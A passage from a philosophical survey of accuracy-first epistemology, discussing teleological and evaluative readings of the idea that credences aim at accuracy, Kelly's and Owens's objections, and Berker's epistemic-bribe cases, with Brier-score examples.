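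Ruth Millikan's work in the 1980s offers a theory of where such functions come from. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, and making the noise isn't, because only the pumping of earlier hearts helps to explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so it is a defective heart rather than some other organ. The wishful thinker's confidence could be a defective credence in the same way. Sullivan-Bissett (2014), in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, aims to use an account of this sort to explain why people deciding what to believe turn at once to the facts, why they can't believe at will, and why beliefs can be correct.

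Whether natural selection would favour accurate credences is less obvious. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. It loses 1 unit of energy if it flees, and 100 if it stays and the rustle is a predator, so it should flee if the probability of a predator is above 0.01. An animal whose credence is a well-founded 0.05 will flee, and so will a panicky one whose credence is 0.6, so selection favours neither. But if fleeing means abandoning a meal and losing 10 units, the threshold rises to 0.1. The first animal then stays and eats, while the second still flees when it should stay.

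Accuracy therefore matters more to a creature that uses the same credence in many decisions. Suppose it acts on a proposition X whenever its credence in X is above a threshold t. Acting when X is false costs t, and failing to act when X is true costs 1 − t. If the thresholds of its decisions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a credence of c has an average cost of

∫ (1 − t) dt from c to 1 = (1 − c)²/2 if X is true, and

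∫ t dt from 0 to c = c²/2 if X is false.

This is exactly half the Brier penalty. Other distributions of thresholds correspond to other measures, and the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that proper scoring rules in general can be built from simple decisions in this way. So one can reasonably argue that selection would push credences towards accuracy, provided creatures face varied decisions and do not keep a separate credence for each.

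The function that pushes beliefs toward truth need not be strong. Steglich-Petersen mentions benefits of beliefs that do not track the truth, such as a good opinion of oneself, extra caution and speed, and he notes evidence that evolution equipped people to form some beliefs in these ways. Nishi Shah turned this into what he called the teleologist's dilemma. If the function is weak enough to allow for wishful thinking, it doesn't explain why a person who consciously considers whether to believe something settles the matter by asking whether it is true. If the function is strong enough to explain that, it implies that wishful beliefs are not beliefs. Velleman was persuaded, and he and Shah then defended a mixed view, in which a weak function operates outside deliberation and a norm contained in the concept of belief governs deliberation.

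Steglich-Petersen thinks the dilemma is spurious. A person can consciously consider only truth while other influences affect her beliefs without her noticing. He reports that he could easily convince himself that he would be better off believing in an afterlife, but that this would do nothing to make him believe in one. In his later work he adds that deliberation about whether something is true shows the same pattern as deliberation about whether to believe it. A person can deliberate about whether something is true without thinking about belief, so the concept of belief is unlikely to explain the pattern.

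Credences raise a further difficulty for Millikan's kind of account, which suits states that are true or false. A belief about food plausibly does its job when it is true, but a credence of 0.3 in rain has no corresponding condition, since it matches neither wet weather nor dry. A natural solution is to assign the function to the system that produces credences, whose job would be to keep inaccuracy penalties low over the long run. If someone has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, her system is then working perfectly, even though her credence will be some distance from the truth however the coin lands. This handles the coin better than a norm requiring credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. It also implies that a single inaccurate credence need not mean that anything has failed.

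### Epistemic consequentialism

Consequentialists in ethics hold that the rightness of an act depends on how much good it leads to. Epistemic consequentialists take a similar view of rational opinion. Greaves and Wallace, for example, described it in terms of bringing about good outcomes. In *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* (2015), Pettigrew argues for probabilism from the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for a credence. His book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) applies the approach to several other norms.

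These arguments have a common structure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pettigrew with describing. The philosopher first chooses a measure of epistemic value, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. She then takes a rule from decision theory, such as the rule against choosing an option when another is better in every possible world. Finally, she proves a theorem about which credences the rule permits, given the measure. The resulting norm requires people to have only credences that the rule permits.

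Other theories have the same structure. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.

| Theory | What is good for its own sake | What the theory ranks | The resulting norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Pleasure without pain | Acts, by the balance of pleasure over pain they produce | Do an act that no alternative outranks |
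| Process reliabilism | True belief | Ways of forming beliefs, by how often the beliefs are true | Form beliefs in a reliable enough way |
| Accuracy-first epistemology | Accurate credences | Credence functions, by dominance or expected accuracy | Have credences that the decision rule permits |

Which norms for credences follow from valuing accuracy depends heavily on the decision rule. With the Brier score as the measure, the rule against dominated options supports probabilism, and the rule of maximising expected value supports conditionalization. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Suppose someone with no evidence about the weather has credence x in rain and 1 − x in no rain. Her penalty is 2(1 − x)² if it rains and 2x² if it doesn't. Her worst possible penalty is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.50. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.98.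 Pettigrew has used a rule of this kind to argue that a person without evidence should divide her credence equally among the possibilities. Someone who accepts his account of value but not the cautious rule has no reason to agree.

On teleological theories, the good is prior to the right because we first identify which credences are good, without saying what anyone ought to believe, whereas on the constitutive reading the explanation starts with a norm. This priority is easy to lose, however, since Joyce's later defence of strict propriety already relies on judgements about which credences are rational.

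### Why evidence matters, and why decision theory fits

"Credences ought to be accurate" and "credences ought to fit the evidence" are different norms, and someone who accepted both as basic could not explain why they go together. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, finds it somewhat fetishistic to tell people to follow their evidence without explaining why they should. If accuracy is an end, people should follow their evidence because that is the best means they have of achieving it.

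For example, a person has credence 0.5 in rain and owns a barometer that she knows is right four times out of five. Before she looks at it, she can calculate her expected Brier penalty for each way of using it. If she ignores it, the expected penalty is 0.25. If she changes her credence to 0.8 when it predicts rain and 0.2 when it doesn't, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she trusts it completely, the expected penalty is 0.20, which is better than ignoring it but worse than giving it the weight she thinks it deserves.

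The calculation starts from her existing opinion of how reliable the barometer is. Someone sure that it is wrong four times out of five would expect exactly the same benefit from treating its readings as evidence for the opposite weather. Owens makes a corresponding point about belief. He argues that the principle that one should take the means to one's ends can explain why evidence matters once a person has recognised it, but not what counts as evidence. The teleological reading therefore needs a separate account of what counts as evidence.

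A second advantage of the teleological reading is its fit with decision theory. A norm of accuracy alone ranks credences given the facts, so someone who doesn't know the facts can't use it to choose between credences. But people constantly pursue ends without knowing which option will achieve them, and decision theory was developed for that situation. Carr describes epistemic utility theory, the formal side of the programme, as an attempt to explain in decision-theoretic terms what it means to aim at truth.

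How far the fit extends depends on the version. A forecaster who intends her numbers to be accurate, and knowingly keeps a pair that would be less accurate than another pair whatever happens, is irrational in the same way as an investor who knowingly keeps the worse of two funds. The function version does not support this comparison. A heart that would pump less well than another in all circumstances is a worse heart, but it is not irrational. An appeal to function can explain why incoherent credences are defective, but a further argument is needed to show that the person who has them is irrational. The consequentialist can use the decision rules directly, provided that the value of accuracy gives people reasons whether or not they care about accuracy.

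### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that people have epistemic obligations even where they have no relevant ends. Almost nobody has any reason to find out how many blades of grass grow on a particular lawn. But if a trustworthy botanist remarks that there are about ten million, a listener who doesn't care ought to become more confident that there are more than a million. Even someone who has tried to avoid learning how a film ends ought to be confident of the ending once she overhears it from a reliable friend. Evidence therefore seems to give people reasons that don't depend on what they want to know.

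This is a serious problem for the intention version. Its defender could say that the listener briefly adopts the aim of getting the number right, but that seems false of the filmgoer, who was hoping to have no opinion. The function version handles these cases better because an organ's function doesn't depend on its owner's interests. Kidneys filter blood even in people who don't know they have kidneys. Similarly, a system whose function is to turn incoming evidence into accurate credences would have that function for lawns and films too. But that function doesn't give the system's owner a reason to care whether it works.

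The first half of the case is a problem for the consequentialist, because if accurate credences are good, it seems that people ought to go out and count grass. Hilary Greaves replies by restricting the theory to which credences to have on one's evidence, leaving open which questions to investigate. Jane Friedman raises a related objection about belief, which Gélineau discusses. If knowledge were an end, people ought to acquire as much of it as they can. But someone who glances at her desk to find her water bottle, and learns only that it is there, does nothing wrong by failing to notice the highlighter and the coffee cup. A restriction like Greaves's also handles this case, because the accuracy measures compare different credences in the same propositions and don't give a better score for having opinions on more of them.

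The restriction looks odd for something meant to be an end. A person who values her health has reason to see a doctor as well as to take the medicine he prescribes. A consequentialist could reply that knowing about the grass has some value, but so little that almost any other use of an afternoon outweighs it. Gélineau doubts this. He imagines being immortal, with unlimited mental capacity and no practical concerns, and asks whether he ought then to seek the truth about the 323rd entry in an old phone book from Wichita, Kansas. He thinks there would be little to envy in such a life. He adds that if true beliefs had this kind of value, the standards for justified belief should vary with the importance of the subject, but they don't.

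This last point is weaker against credences. Suppose we multiply each proposition's Brier penalty by a weight reflecting its importance, perhaps 1,000 for a friend's health and 0.001 for the grass. As long as every weight is positive, a person still expects her own credence in each proposition to do best, and incoherent credences are still dominated by coherent ones. If the weight for the grass were zero, every credence about it would do equally well, and the botanist's remark would give the listener no reason to change hers. The consequentialist therefore needs accuracy about the grass to be worth something, however little. Kelly's case depends on whether it is worth anything at all to a person who doesn't care.

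### The exclusivity objection

A person's ends can compete with one another, as when someone who wants to go to the gym and watch a film cuts the workout short to be home in time. Owens objects that nothing comparable happens with belief. He contrasts belief with guessing, which does aim at truth. A contestant with no idea of the answer to a million-dollar question should guess anyway, because her aim of guessing correctly combines with her aim of winning the money. But she shouldn't believe the answer she gives, however large the prize, and she can't get herself to believe it by thinking about the money.

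Atkinson (2019), in *Weighing Aims in Doxastic Deliberation*, sets out the objector's argument. If an activity has an aim, a person must be able to weigh that aim against others when she deliberates. But only reasons that bear on truth can influence deliberation about what to believe. The objector concludes that such deliberation leaves no room for weighing aims and so has no real aim.

Owens considers two possible responses. One is that believers care more than guessers about avoiding error. He finds this incredible, because no sane person would rather avoid a mistaken belief about the size of the world's population than have even a 0.1 per cent chance of a million dollars. The other is to count only intellectual aims. He says this makes it harder to see why people should be bound by norms that ignore so much of what matters to them, even though the point of introducing an aim was to explain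 the authority of those norms.

Part of his case doesn't apply to credences. He argues that a truth aim can't settle how much evidence is enough for belief, since this depends on matters such as the importance of the question. A credence needs no such threshold, because it can rise and fall with the strength of the evidence. But his main objection is at least as strong for credences as for beliefs. If someone were offered a million dollars to have credence 0.9 that a fair coin will land heads, having that credence would raise her expected Brier penalty by 0.16. Anyone who weighed accuracy against money would accept at once. Yet reflecting on the offer won't move her credence from 0.5.

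Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Aims and Exclusivity*, says that an account of belief must either explain why only considerations of truth count in deliberation or show that other considerations can count too. Conor McHugh argues that they can. He describes a person with strong evidence that a friend has committed a terrible crime. The evidence permits but doesn't compel her to believe it, and McHugh thinks her concern for the friendship can then help determine whether she does. Atkinson suspects that she believes in her friend's guilt and merely acts as though he were innocent. McHugh's proposal seems even harder to apply to credences. She might postpone a verdict for the sake of the friendship, but that wouldn't make it reasonable to lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.5.

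Steglich-Petersen argues that some aims exclude each other. Someone who wants to spend the summer both perfecting her golf swing and catching up on her research has to choose, and once she has chosen golf, the research no longer affects how she swings. Similarly, she may decide for practical reasons whether to form a belief about a restaurant's opening hours, but after that only evidence is relevant. Critics, including Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof, reply that her choice is about whether to inquire. Steglich-Petersen answers in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again* that an aim can govern deliberation without her having first decided to adopt it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why she can't abandon the aim in the middle of deliberating for a large enough prize, as she could abandon golf.

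Atkinson's own solution is that a person has two aims in every case, to believe a proposition only if it is true and to believe its negation only if that is true. She weighs these against each other by comparing the evidence on each side. For plain belief the two aims hardly conflict, since someone who believes neither proposition fulfils both. The conflict is clearer for credences. If a person raises her credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.8, her penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.04 if it rains and rises from 0.49 to 0.64 if it doesn't. She can't reduce one penalty without increasing the other, so she has to balance them. But this looks like allowing for two possible outcomes of a single aim, as an archer allows for a wind that may or may not blow. Owens could accept it and still ask why she never weighs money as well.

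The objection applies to the intention version and to the intentional half of Velleman's account. It doesn't apply to functions, because a thing can have a function, as the heart has the function of pumping blood, without weighing it against other goals. Consequentialists can also accept that people don't weigh accuracy against money when they form credences, since their theory is about what makes credences rational and need not describe how anyone deliberates. But they have to explain why accuracy is the only value that counts. One answer is that "epistemically rational" just means rational with accuracy as the sole value, much as a good chess move is good only for winning. Money is then irrelevant by definition, but someone offered the million dollars may reasonably ask why she should care about being epistemically rational in this case.

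### Teleology without consequentialism

If accurate credences are a good to be promoted, it is natural to want as many of them as possible, even if that means having a few inaccurate ones. Consequentialists therefore face the problem of epistemic bribes, in which one unreasonable credence would bring many accurate ones. Not every teleological view has this implication. Owens considers the aim of holding a particular belief only if it is true, which nobody can achieve by believing something false for the sake of other truths. Views that appeal to functions can avoid the implication too, because a function can be equally specific.

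Gélineau argues that epistemic teleology in general need not be consequentialist. He treats "epistemic value" as a placeholder for the role of truth in explaining epistemic norms, without implying that true beliefs are good in the way a utilitarian thinks pleasure is good. A teleologist may therefore ask only whether a person formed a particular belief in a way likely to reach the truth, and ignore its effects on other beliefs.

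In his 1967 theory of scientific acceptance, Isaac Levi held that a scientist should accept the hypothesis with the greatest expected value, where value combines truth with informativeness and excludes any later effects of accepting the hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is both more probable and more informative than its rival, but accepting the rival would get the scientist admitted to a project that would lead to many discoveries. On Levi's theory, she should still accept the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "restricted consequentialism" but acknowledges that some philosophers would not call it consequentialism.

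The difference between the two restrictions matters for credences because the dominance argument adds up penalties across propositions. A theory that excludes later effects, as Levi's does, can still add them up. If we extend Gélineau's proposal to credences and assess each one separately, we lose the argument for probabilism. He could avoid this by treating the whole credence function as the thing a person forms, but then he would have to allow trade-offs among its credences.

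Gélineau also concedes that his account describes the structure of epistemic norms and doesn't explain why anyone should obey them. He suggests that people may have reason to obey them because some true beliefs are useful, or because they owe it to others who rely on their word, though he doubts that either explanation covers every case. The Penny Black collector has a reason to examine stamps because she wants a Penny Black. If people don't want accuracy, and no value gives them a reason to pursue it regardless of what they want, accuracy can still determine which credences are better, but calling it an end adds little.

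## Accuracy as a standard for ranking credences

On the evaluative reading, "credences aim at accuracy" means only that accuracy is a standard for ranking credences. In the same way, a geographer can rank old maps of an island by how closely they match its coastline, even if an artist drew one of them as decoration and didn't care where the bays were. The ranking doesn't imply that the artist was aiming at accuracy, or that anyone ought to draw a better map.

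The evaluative reading drops the purpose that the teleological reading attributes to credences, so it doesn't have to explain whose purpose it is. When a person wakes to the sound of dripping, her credence in rain is accurate to some degree, whatever she or her perceptual system was trying to do. Kelly's filmgoer has a more accurate opinion of the ending once she overhears it, even though she hoped to have no opinion about it. Owens's objection that people can't weigh accuracy against money no longer applies either, because a prize for being 90 per cent confident of heads doesn't improve that credence's rank for accuracy.

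The evaluative reading also drops the duty that the constitutive reading imposes. If a fair coin lands heads, a credence of 0.5 in heads ranks below certainty, but the person who has it hasn't broken a rule requiring credence 1. The evaluative reading doesn't use the ranking to define what a credence is, so it is no objection that any number written next to a proposition also has a Brier score.

The claim that accuracy is a standard for ranking credences is minimal, and its defenders have to show that it can support norms such as probabilism. Konek and Levinstein have developed the idea in the most detail.

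### The shopping list and the detective's record

The starting point is an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what she thinks he is buying. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. His mistake is in what he did, so it would be absurd to correct it by changing the word on his list. The detective should correct her mistake by changing the word, because the mistake is in her record.

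The list stands for desires and the record for beliefs. Philosophers say that desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit and beliefs a mind-to-world one, but they disagree about what the metaphor means. On Michael Smith's causal account, a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist and move the person to change things. Lloyd Humberstone explains the metaphor by a background intention not to believe something if it is false, which brings his view close to the intention version of the teleological reading.

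Konek and Levinstein follow Anscombe in treating direction of fit as a claim about what makes actions and beliefs good. An action is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy the agent's desires, and a belief is good to the extent that it represents the world accurately. They say this isn't an account of what beliefs and desires are, so it isn't a version of the constitutive reading.

Beliefs can change the world. In one of their examples, God believes that there is light when there is none, and the belief causes there to be light. They hold that the belief has no epistemic value while it is false, and that once it is true it has value only because it matches the world, not because it produced the light.

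### The value of a state and the value of an act

The same contrast applies to having a credence and coming to have it. The value of a credal state p in a possible world w is just its inaccuracy with the sign reversed:

V(p, w) = −I(p, w)

With the Brier score as the measure I, a credence of 0.8 in rain has a value of −0.04 if it rains and −0.64 if it doesn't. The value of an act A also depends on what the act would help to bring about:

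V(A, w) = [c(w‖A) / c(w)] × u(w)

Here u(w) measures how much the agent wants w to be the actual world, c(w) is her credence that it is, and c(w‖A) is her credence in w on the supposition that she were to do A. The ratio c(w‖A)/c(w) is above 1 if she thinks the act would help bring w about. For example, if c(w) is 0.3, c(w‖A) is 0.4 and u(w) is 10, the act's value at w is about 13.3.

The formula for states contains no such ratio. In a practical decision, leaving it out would be a serious mistake. Konek and Levinstein imagine someone deciding each evening whether to turn on the oven. Whether she eats well or goes hungry, she would rather not have paid for gas. If she ignored the oven's effect on her dinner, she would conclude that she should never turn it on. Leonard Savage's decision theory, which uses probabilities that take no account of the act, is therefore meant only for cases where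 acts make no difference to those probabilities. Konek and Levinstein argue that this way of calculating is correct for credal states even without the restriction, because the effects of a credence are not what makes it good or bad.

They then connect value to preference. A rational person's preferences follow her best estimates of how valuable the options are. If her present credences are c, she should rank state p at least as high as state q if and only if

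Est_c(I(p)) ≤ Est_c(I(q))

where Est_c(I(p)) is her estimate of the inaccuracy of p. This is normally the expected penalty, Σ c(w) × I(p, w), summed over the possible worlds. She calculates it with the credences she has now, and doesn't revise them on the supposition that she had p instead.

Someone who cared only about accuracy and was choosing which credences to adopt would assess the act of adopting p by replacing c(w) with her credence in w on the supposition that she adopted p. The two calculations agree if her opinions have no effect on the facts they concern. Otherwise, the best act can lead to a state that she should not prefer. Konek and Levinstein can therefore hold that accepting an epistemic bribe may be the best thing to do for the sake of accuracy, yet leaves a person with irrational credences.

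Estimates and expected penalties differ in one kind of case. A person who is 90 per cent confident that a coin she knows to be fair will land heads still expects her own credence to be the most accurate. Konek and Levinstein reply that someone who knows the chances should base her estimates on them, even where her own credences differ, so the person in this example ought to prefer a credence of 0.5. They defend this by assessing the accuracy of the estimates themselves. The corrected estimates have higher expected accuracy on every chance function that her evidence allows. But the rule that estimates should be based on known chances is a further principle, which they do not claim holds in every case, and it doesn't follow from the ranking of states by accuracy.

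They therefore count a person as epistemically irrational if and only if she prefers some other credal state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. They say that this tells people "where or where not to be, not what to do". Building the Large Hadron Collider made physicists' opinions more accurate, and reading your sister's diary might do the same for yours, but declining to do either is not epistemically irrational. In their view, judging an act by the accuracy it produces is a practical assessment, even if accuracy is all the agent wants.

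### In what sense the theory is consequentialist

Konek and Levinstein call their view "fully consequentialist" because they take the epistemic good to completely determine which states are epistemically right. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, describes the same order of explanation when he asks whether facts about what we ought to believe rest on facts about the value of being in certain cognitive states. Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, uses "consequentialism" more narrowly, for theories on which a thing's value derives from the value of its total consequences. By that definition, Konek and Levinstein are not consequentialists about credal states, since they disregard what a state causes.

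Their theory is an evaluative reading because its rule ranks states regardless of whether anyone intends or wants accuracy, or how much accuracy a state would bring about. They compare these rankings to the judgments of a pure observer, who assesses the success of her inquiry without wanting to influence what she is studying.

They haven't given up all talk of ends, though. They consider an objection they associate with Carr: a theory about states can't show that epistemic norms are good means to accuracy, because it sometimes requires credences that are certain to be less accurate than others the person could have had. They reply with an analogy about choosing a birthday present. One strategy is to buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. Another is to pay attention to her and buy what you think she most wants. The pill may well produce a closer match between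 present and desire, but only the second strategy achieves the match in the right way, by fitting the present to her desires. Similarly, they argue, epistemic norms are good means to accuracy achieved by fitting credences to the world.

This answers the complaint about the pill, but the analogy works partly because the person buying a present has a purpose, which is to give his partner something she would like. Drugging her would not serve that purpose. If epistemic norms are binding because they are means to achieving accuracy in the right way, then accuracy achieved in that way is an end, though a narrower one than accuracy achieved in any way. Konek and Levinstein's rule for ranking credences doesn't assume an end, but their explanation of why people are bound by it seems to need one.

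### Rationality as a way of being good

Wedgwood does without ends more completely. He has defended a constitutive norm for belief, but here he starts from rankings and tries to explain norms in terms of them. On this approach, to call a belief rational or irrational is to say that it is good or bad in a certain way. Beliefs have this value in themselves, as a figure has symmetry, and need not promote anything. He accepts the word "aim" only as a metaphor for a fundamental value.

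A requirement of rationality is a condition that credences must meet to be at the top of the ranking. That is, rationality requires whatever is true of every system of credences that is available to a person at a given moment and at least as rational as any other available to her. For example, if her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1 in all of these systems, then rationality requires that they add up to 1.

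Wedgwood ranks credences in two ways. The first is by correctness, his term for what accuracy-firsters call accuracy. The second is by rationality, which he measures by expected inaccuracy because nobody knows all the facts. He supposes that for each thinker at each time there is a rational probability function. Her credences are irrational to the extent that their expected inaccuracy, calculated with this function, exceeds the lowest available.

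If the rational probability of rain is 0.5, for example, credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have the lowest possible expected Brier penalty, 0.50.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Expected penalty | Degree of irrationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

The credences in the last row obey the probability axioms, unlike those in the row above, yet they count as sixteen times as irrational. That seems sensible, because gross overconfidence is usually worse than slight incoherence. The dominance argument can't justify this ranking, since no other credences dominate 0.9 and 0.1.

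Much therefore depends on the rational probability function. Wedgwood pictures it as the advice of an angel inside the thinker's head. The angel knows the logical and conceptual truths and everything relevant about the thinker's present state of mind, but is uncertain about much of the outside world. In the version he develops most fully, the angel's probabilities are coherent, give probability 1 to the thinker's evidence, and otherwise stay as close as possible to what the thinker believed a moment earlier.

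Wedgwood also says that this function "should be guiding" the thinker, which is a norm. Under a strictly proper inaccuracy measure, the most rational credences are the ones that match the function. The measure determines how bad other credences are, but has little to do with which ones are most rational. He acknowledges that his account doesn't derive all the features of rational belief from the value of truth, and he thinks the search for one that does is hopeless.

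Wedgwood's approach better handles Littlejohn's worry that a person with no credences would receive a perfect score of 0. Wedgwood suggests that the correctness of credences in different sets of propositions may not be comparable, and that having no attitude at all may fall outside the ranking. A ranking can leave some things unranked without being defective. If accuracy were a goal, it would be harder to avoid asking whether having no opinions is a good way to achieve it.

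### Respecting accuracy

Sylvan, in *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, agrees that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value but denies that the basic response to something valuable is to produce more of it. Friendship is valuable, but that doesn't justify betraying a friend to cause several new friendships between other people. Likewise, the value of persons requires us to treat existing people well, but doesn't make having babies a basic duty. Sylvan calls his view Epistemic Kantianism because it treats accuracy much as many Kantians treat persons, as having a value that calls first of all for respect.

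On Sylvan's view, we have no general obligation to produce accurate opinions, but we ought to ensure that the opinions we have are accurate, where "ensure" means something like "certify". This accounts for both halves of Kelly's case. Nobody has to count the grass, but a listener who has an opinion about it should heed the botanist. Sylvan adds that a badly false belief is no less epistemically bad when its subject is boring.

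Sylvan adapts his idea of respect from Stephen Darwall, who describes one kind of respect as giving a thing its proper weight when deliberating, as people can do with the law or someone's feelings. To respect accuracy, in the sense that matters most to Sylvan, is to hold an opinion that the evidence supports and to hold it out of sensitivity to that support. Evidence can mislead, so a person can respect accuracy and still be wrong. If someone becomes certain on a whim that it will rain, and it does, her credence has a perfect Brier score but disrespects accuracy, and Sylvan counts it as bad in at least one way. He has no objection to people's credences minimising expected inaccuracy relative to their evidence, but he thinks this matters because it is how a person with credences respects accuracy.

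One of Sylvan's arguments against consequentialism concerns a person who follows her evidence carefully but is wrong about almost everything because a demon deceives her. Many philosophers think her beliefs are justified, not merely excusable. If accuracy is only something to produce, it is puzzling that she gets credit for a method that produces so little of it. A consequentialist could answer that rationality depends on expected results, as it does for Jackson's doctor, who rightly chooses the drug that only relieves the symptoms. Sylvan replies that this builds the person's own perspective into the theory without explaining why that perspective matters.

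In *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Sylvan thinks Wedgwood's view has a similar problem. He points out that a toaster that is good here would not be good in a world where different laws of nature stopped it from toasting. But well-founded beliefs still seem good in the demon's world, although they have no reliable tendency to be true there. Wedgwood can answer that these beliefs minimise expected incorrectness, calculated with the probabilities that should guide the deceived person. That answer depends on Wedgwood's rational probability function, and so on the norm he uses to introduce it.

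Sylvan explicitly recognises one fundamental epistemic norm, which is to respect accuracy. He therefore drops the duty to bring accuracy about but keeps a duty towards it, which places him at the edge of the evaluative reading. Unlike constitutive theorists, he doesn't claim that being subject to this norm is what makes a state a credence.

### Why a low rank should be irrational

A rose that comes last in a flower show isn't irrational, even if every possible judge would place it last. If accuracy only ranks credences, it is not obvious why credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain deserve harsher criticism than the rose does.

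Konek and Levinstein can explain part of the difference. Suppose it is going to rain, and someone who doesn't yet know this has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Certainty of rain would be more accurate, but by her own estimates it has an expected total Brier penalty of 1, compared with 0.5 for her current credences, so she has no reason to prefer it. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, however, can work out that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate whatever the weather, so she ought to prefer them to her own. Ranking lower in every possible world therefore affects what a person should prefer, while ranking lower in the actual world need not.

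But preferring another state to one's own isn't always irrational. A short man may wish he were tall, and that doesn't make his height irrational. Decision theory's rule against dominated options usually supplies the missing step from preference to irrationality. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Konek and Levinstein, and also Sylvan, support the idea that different principles govern credences and actions, so this rule could hold for credences even where it fails for actions.

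Christopher Meacham, whose argument Sylvan endorses, points out that a decision rule is not itself a claim about the value of truth. If a philosopher derives a norm from a measure of accuracy and a decision rule, the justification rests on both. Similarly, someone could hold that pleasure is the only good and also that people have several independent duties, but it would be absurd to call the resulting rules purely hedonistic. Defenders of the evaluative reading therefore still have to explain why the decision rule applies to credences.

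One answer is that a credence, unlike a height, is an opinion about how things are. The detective would be inconsistent if she judged that "margarine" would make her record more accurate but left "butter" on the page. Similarly, a person who keeps her credences while judging that others would be more accurate has conflicting opinions, whereas the short man has no conflicting opinions about his height. This seems the most promising defence of Konek and Levinstein's account. But it assumes the norm that a person's credences ought to agree with her own estimates of accuracy. If credences are subject to this norm because of what credences are, then a modest form of the constitutive reading is correct. The norm would require only that people not keep credences they themselves judge to be less accurate than others, not that they have credence 1 in every truth.

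Sylvan discusses a different suggestion from Joyce, that a consequentialist framework applies only to agents who are committed to using their credences for what credences characteristically do, such as estimating truth values or setting prices for bets. A bookmaker has an obvious reason not to use estimates she knows are needlessly far from the truth. On this view, the ranking gets its authority from the end for which the agent uses her credences, which need not have played any part in forming them. The suggestion is less convincing for someone who wakes to the sound of dripping and has no use for an estimate. Sylvan thinks it suits guesses and bets better than ordinary belief.

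Wedgwood's definition seems to avoid the question of why low-ranked credences are irrational, because it defines "irrational" as low in a certain ranking. It does this without appealing to an end, but it makes the charge of irrationality weaker than it sounds. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could accept that her credences rank low and ask why that matters. If Wedgwood replies that she should have followed the probabilities that ought to guide her, he is relying on a norm. Sylvan can reply more directly that she has failed to respect accuracy, but this openly appeals to a duty.

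The only answer that adds neither a norm nor an end is to give up the charge of irrationality. Suppose a map gives the height of one hill as 100 metres in one place and 120 metres in another. Giving 110 metres in both places would reduce the total squared error whatever the hill's true height. We can know this without measuring the hill, just as we can know that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are needlessly inaccurate without checking the weather. This is a defect, and it may be all that matters to someone comparing maps or grading forecasters, but nobody would call the map irrational. Whether its maker deserves criticism depends on what she was trying to do, or on what she owed the map's users.

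## Cases where one inaccurate credence makes many others accurate

The problem of epistemic bribes also arises for plain belief, as in a case Roderick Firth described in 1978. Berker discusses a version from Richard Fumerton, in which a scientist has become an atheist after long and careful thought. The only organisation that might fund his research gives grants only to believers. He is too bad a liar to fool its review board, so he will get the money only if he comes to believe in God. The grant would enable him to form many true beliefs about important matters and correct many false ones.

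Most people would agree that a belief in God formed for this reason would not be justified, however much the scientist went on to discover. Carrie Jenkins (2007) and several other philosophers used similar cases, but Berker notes that they used them only against very crude theories. He argues that such cases are also a problem for sophisticated ones.

### The separateness of propositions

Berker charges that epistemic consequentialists ignore the separateness of propositions. He models this on the objection, which John Rawls made famous, that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A person may sensibly accept a painful filling now to avoid worse toothache later. Utilitarians reason in the same way about different people, so that a large enough benefit to some can justify harming another. Berker thinks that what a belief in one proposition does for a person's other beliefs has no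 bearing on whether she is justified in holding it.

Berker thinks his charge is harder to resist than the charge against utilitarianism that it imitates. Nearly everyone accepts that a benefit to many people can sometimes outweigh a harm to one, so a utilitarian can argue about when it does. Berker thinks a similar reply is unavailable for belief, because trade-offs between propositions are never acceptable there. His charge also applies to theories on which true beliefs are good whether or not anyone cares about them, whereas Kelly's objection about the blades of grass works only against theories that start from the goals people actually have.

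A consequentialist could exclude the scientist's discoveries by counting only the beliefs he has now, or by ignoring anything that a belief causes. Berker finds both restrictions arbitrary. If true beliefs are valuable, it is hard to see why next year's should not count. Someone who is deliberating also wants to reach the right answer when she finishes, even if that takes another ten minutes. His main reply, though, is that some trade-offs take place within a single moment.

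In one of his examples, someone is trying to solve a paradox made up of three equally compelling propositions that can't all be true. She has excellent evidence that exactly one of them is false. After a few minutes she gives up and goes back to believing all three. She now has two true beliefs and one false one, which seems better than suspending judgement on all three, yet she is plainly not justified in believing them all.

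This example causes less trouble for accuracy-first epistemology than for a theory that counts true and false beliefs. Certainty in all three propositions has a total Brier penalty of 1. The sensible credence of 2/3 in each has a penalty of 1/9 for each of the two truths and 4/9 for the falsehood. The total is about 0.67, so these credences are more accurate whichever proposition is false.

Another of Berker's examples targets process reliabilism, which ranks ways of forming beliefs. In it, whenever someone considers whether a number is prime, she concludes that it isn't. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, so this method is right almost every time in the long run, but it doesn't justify her in believing that 7 is not prime. This causes no trouble for accuracy-firsters either, because she could correct her opinion about 7 without making any of her other opinions worse. For an unreasonable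 credence to improve her overall accuracy, the accuracy of her other credences has to depend on it.

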